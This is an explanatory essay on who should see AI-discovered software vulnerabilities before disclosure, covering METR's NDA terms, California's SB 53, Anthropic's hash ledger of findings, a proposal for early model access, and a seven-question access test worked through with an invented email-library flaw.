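METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published result. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" (METR, 2026).

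METR used better terms for its review of four developers earlier in the year. The companies could remove their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report. Any of them could still have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Better terms give an evaluator more freedom but can't remove its need for good relationships with the companies. METR acknowledged that this need affected some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted removals.

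The law sometimes limits what a contract can forbid. California's *SB 53* (2025) bars developers of the largest AI models from using a contract to stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a serious danger. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees may also report violations of the law's transparency rules.

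This provision protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The provision doesn't help METR because outside evaluators aren't employees of the developer. Most software flaws also fall far below its threshold.

A contract covering an embargoed finding should state that the recipient may report crimes and serious dangers to the authorities. Its restrictions on disclosing the flaw should end with the embargo. It should keep the details of the flaw confidential, but not every unwelcome conclusion drawn from them. For example, an evaluator can tell the public that a repair failed without explaining how to get past it.

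### What a published hash can show

Outsiders can't check what a finder knew, or when, while the details are secret. Anthropic's ledger partly solves this by publishing a hash of each finding. The hash works like a fingerprint of the file and doesn't reveal the contents unless they are easy to guess.

Anthropic explains on the ledger's information page that it writes each finding in a fixed format, with the fields in a set order and no extra spaces, so that the same facts always produce the same file. It then hashes the file with SHA-3-512, a standard method. If the file it later publishes matches the hash, Anthropic can't have changed the description since it published the hash. The file contains the location of the error and the steps to reproduce it, but only a second hash for the proof of concept, so Anthropic can publish the file without the attack code and still show later which code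 it had.

#### What the ledger cannot prove

The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns on its dashboard that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Proving that a hash existed by a certain day requires a dated copy kept by someone outside the company. Coopersmith created such a record of the dashboard's totals when he quoted them on a public mailing list on 23 May, and anyone could do the same for the hashes.

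A matching hash also doesn't show that a flaw is real, since a false alarm can be hashed too. It doesn't show that Anthropic found the flaw first, either. Garrity found several entries in June whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer, and noted that the security company Aisle had discovered and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

The ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so on 2 November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidate findings. It covers flaws in open-source software, so it provides no evidence about flaws in Anthropic's own models. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only a hash and a date and can't check why.

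Outsiders can still use the ledger to notice when a disclosure is late. In June, Garrity counted ten unrevealed findings that had passed the 90-day deadline. Without the ledger, he couldn't have known they existed.

The ledger's main omission for an access rule is that it doesn't record who has read a finding. A coordinator could use the same method to record this, by listing each recipient and the time of access, publishing a hash of the list during the embargo, and revealing the list afterwards. The hashed file would also need to contain a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess likely combinations of well-known companies and check each one against the hash. This would stop a coordinator from quietly rewriting the list after a leak, but not from leaving somebody off the original list.

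### Access to a model and access to its findings

Four Comcast employees have proposed public rules for deciding who may use powerful AI models early. In an essay published by Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, they call the idea "Responsible Advanced Access". They argue that AI developers currently make these decisions privately, which may leave parts of critical infrastructure unprotected and give some companies an unexplained advantage over competitors.

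The essay argues that any such scheme should specify five things: who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates, and who sets the rules and penalties. Organisations would qualify if disrupting them would harm national security, the economy or public safety, or if their technology made them especially likely to produce useful findings. The employees' company, Comcast, would have a good chance of qualifying because it runs a large communications network, a type of infrastructure the essay warns could be left out.

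These criteria are reasonable for deciding who gets a model, but they would be a poor way to decide who receives findings. Someone with a model can search any code they can obtain, while someone with a finding learns about one flaw. A power company is important enough to be given a model to check its own systems, but it doesn't need to know about a flaw in software it doesn't run. The volunteer who maintains a small library might never qualify for the model, but must receive any finding about that library.

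People who use the model also produce new findings, and each finding needs its own access decision. The essay says participants should promptly share lessons with their peers. They could explain how they tested a system or what kinds of bugs they found, but sharing a lesson that identifies an unpatched flaw counts as disclosing it.

Two of the essay's ideas apply equally well to findings. Applicants should be able to read the criteria before they apply, and everyone should know the penalties before someone breaks the rules. But the essay doesn't answer the hard question of how much risk makes an organisation eligible.

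### A test for deciding access

The following test isn't an existing standard. It combines Openwall's definition of need, CERT/CC's rules on acceptance and end dates, the kernel team's practice of listing everyone who has been told, and the case for clear criteria. Before sending anything, whoever controls the finding asks:

1. **Action:** What will this recipient do before publication that reduces harm?
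2. **Information:** What is the least it needs to do that?
3. **Acceptance:** Has it agreed to the terms before seeing the details?
4. **Onward sharing:** Which named people may see the information, and who approves additions?
5. **Conflicts:** Does it have clients, products or legal duties that could lead it to use or share the information in other ways?
6. **End:** At what date and time do the restrictions stop?
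7. **Record:** Who has noted what the recipient received, and when?

An applicant that cannot answer the first question must wait for publication. A conflict of interest usually changes how much a recipient gets, or how early, and excludes the recipient only if no safeguard would work.

#### An invented example

Suppose an AI model discovers a flaw in Harbour, an imaginary free library that email servers use to open compressed files. The flaw would let an attacker take over a server by sending it a malicious attachment. The finder reports the flaw to Harbour's maintainer on day 0. The maintainer finishes a patch on day 16 and will publish it at 14:00 UTC on day 30.

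| Applicant | Action before publication | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage consultant | Checks that the flaw is real | The full report | Three days before day 0 |
| Maintainer | Writes the patch | The full report and proof of concept | Day 0 |
| Distributor | Builds and tests update packages | The patch, the affected versions and a test file | Day 16 |
| Security vendor | Writes a rule that blocks malicious attachments | A description of the trigger and a harmless sample | Day 27 |
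| Government agency | Prepares its own servers and a public warning | The severity, the release time and a temporary precaution | Day 28 |
| Evaluator | None | A hash of the report, then the published details | Day 0, then day 30 |

The evaluator wants the finding as evidence of how well the AI model can hack. That interest is legitimate, but the evaluator can wait, and the hash will let them check that nobody has altered the report in the meantime. If the flaw were in the AI model itself, the evaluator could help by testing the repair and would have a much better claim to see the finding during the embargo.

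Everyone else except the maintainer must accept the embargo terms before seeing the findings. The finder should ask the maintainer to agree to the embargo but send the report even if the maintainer refuses, because nobody else is responsible for the patch.

The consultant discloses that one of her clients uses Harbour, so the finder gives the work to a colleague who doesn't advise that client. The distributor names three engineers and must ask before adding a fourth. The security vendor, whose email filter competes with others, may prepare its filtering rule but must keep it switched off until publication, unless the maintainer agrees that attacks have begun. The vendor may not advertise its early access.

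The finder's record can help trace a leak. If a line from the patch appears on a forum on day 20, the security vendor and the agency are unlikely sources, because neither has received anything by then.

#### A case the test leaves undecided

Suppose that on day 5 the agency asks to warn 60 hospitals immediately. The hospitals could act on the warning by stopping their servers from opening compressed attachments until the patch arrives. The warning would fit in two sentences, and all the hospitals have accepted the terms.

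If one recipient in a thousand leaks, the rate CERT/CC uses as an illustration, telling the agency and 60 hospitals adds almost six percentage points to the chance of a leak. The warning also has to name Harbour and the feature to switch off, so anyone who reads it and has a capable AI model would know where to search. And the agency belongs to the same ministry as an intelligence service that might want to use the flaw.

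But if attackers find the flaw independently, the hospitals could be exposed until day 30. Whether to warn them depends mainly on how likely that is, and nobody involved knows. The test can reduce the risk of warning them, for example by limiting the warning to hospitals that run Harbour, but it doesn't measure how likely independent discovery is. The maintainer and the finder would have to make a judgment, write down their reasons, and reconsider if a second person reported the same flaw.
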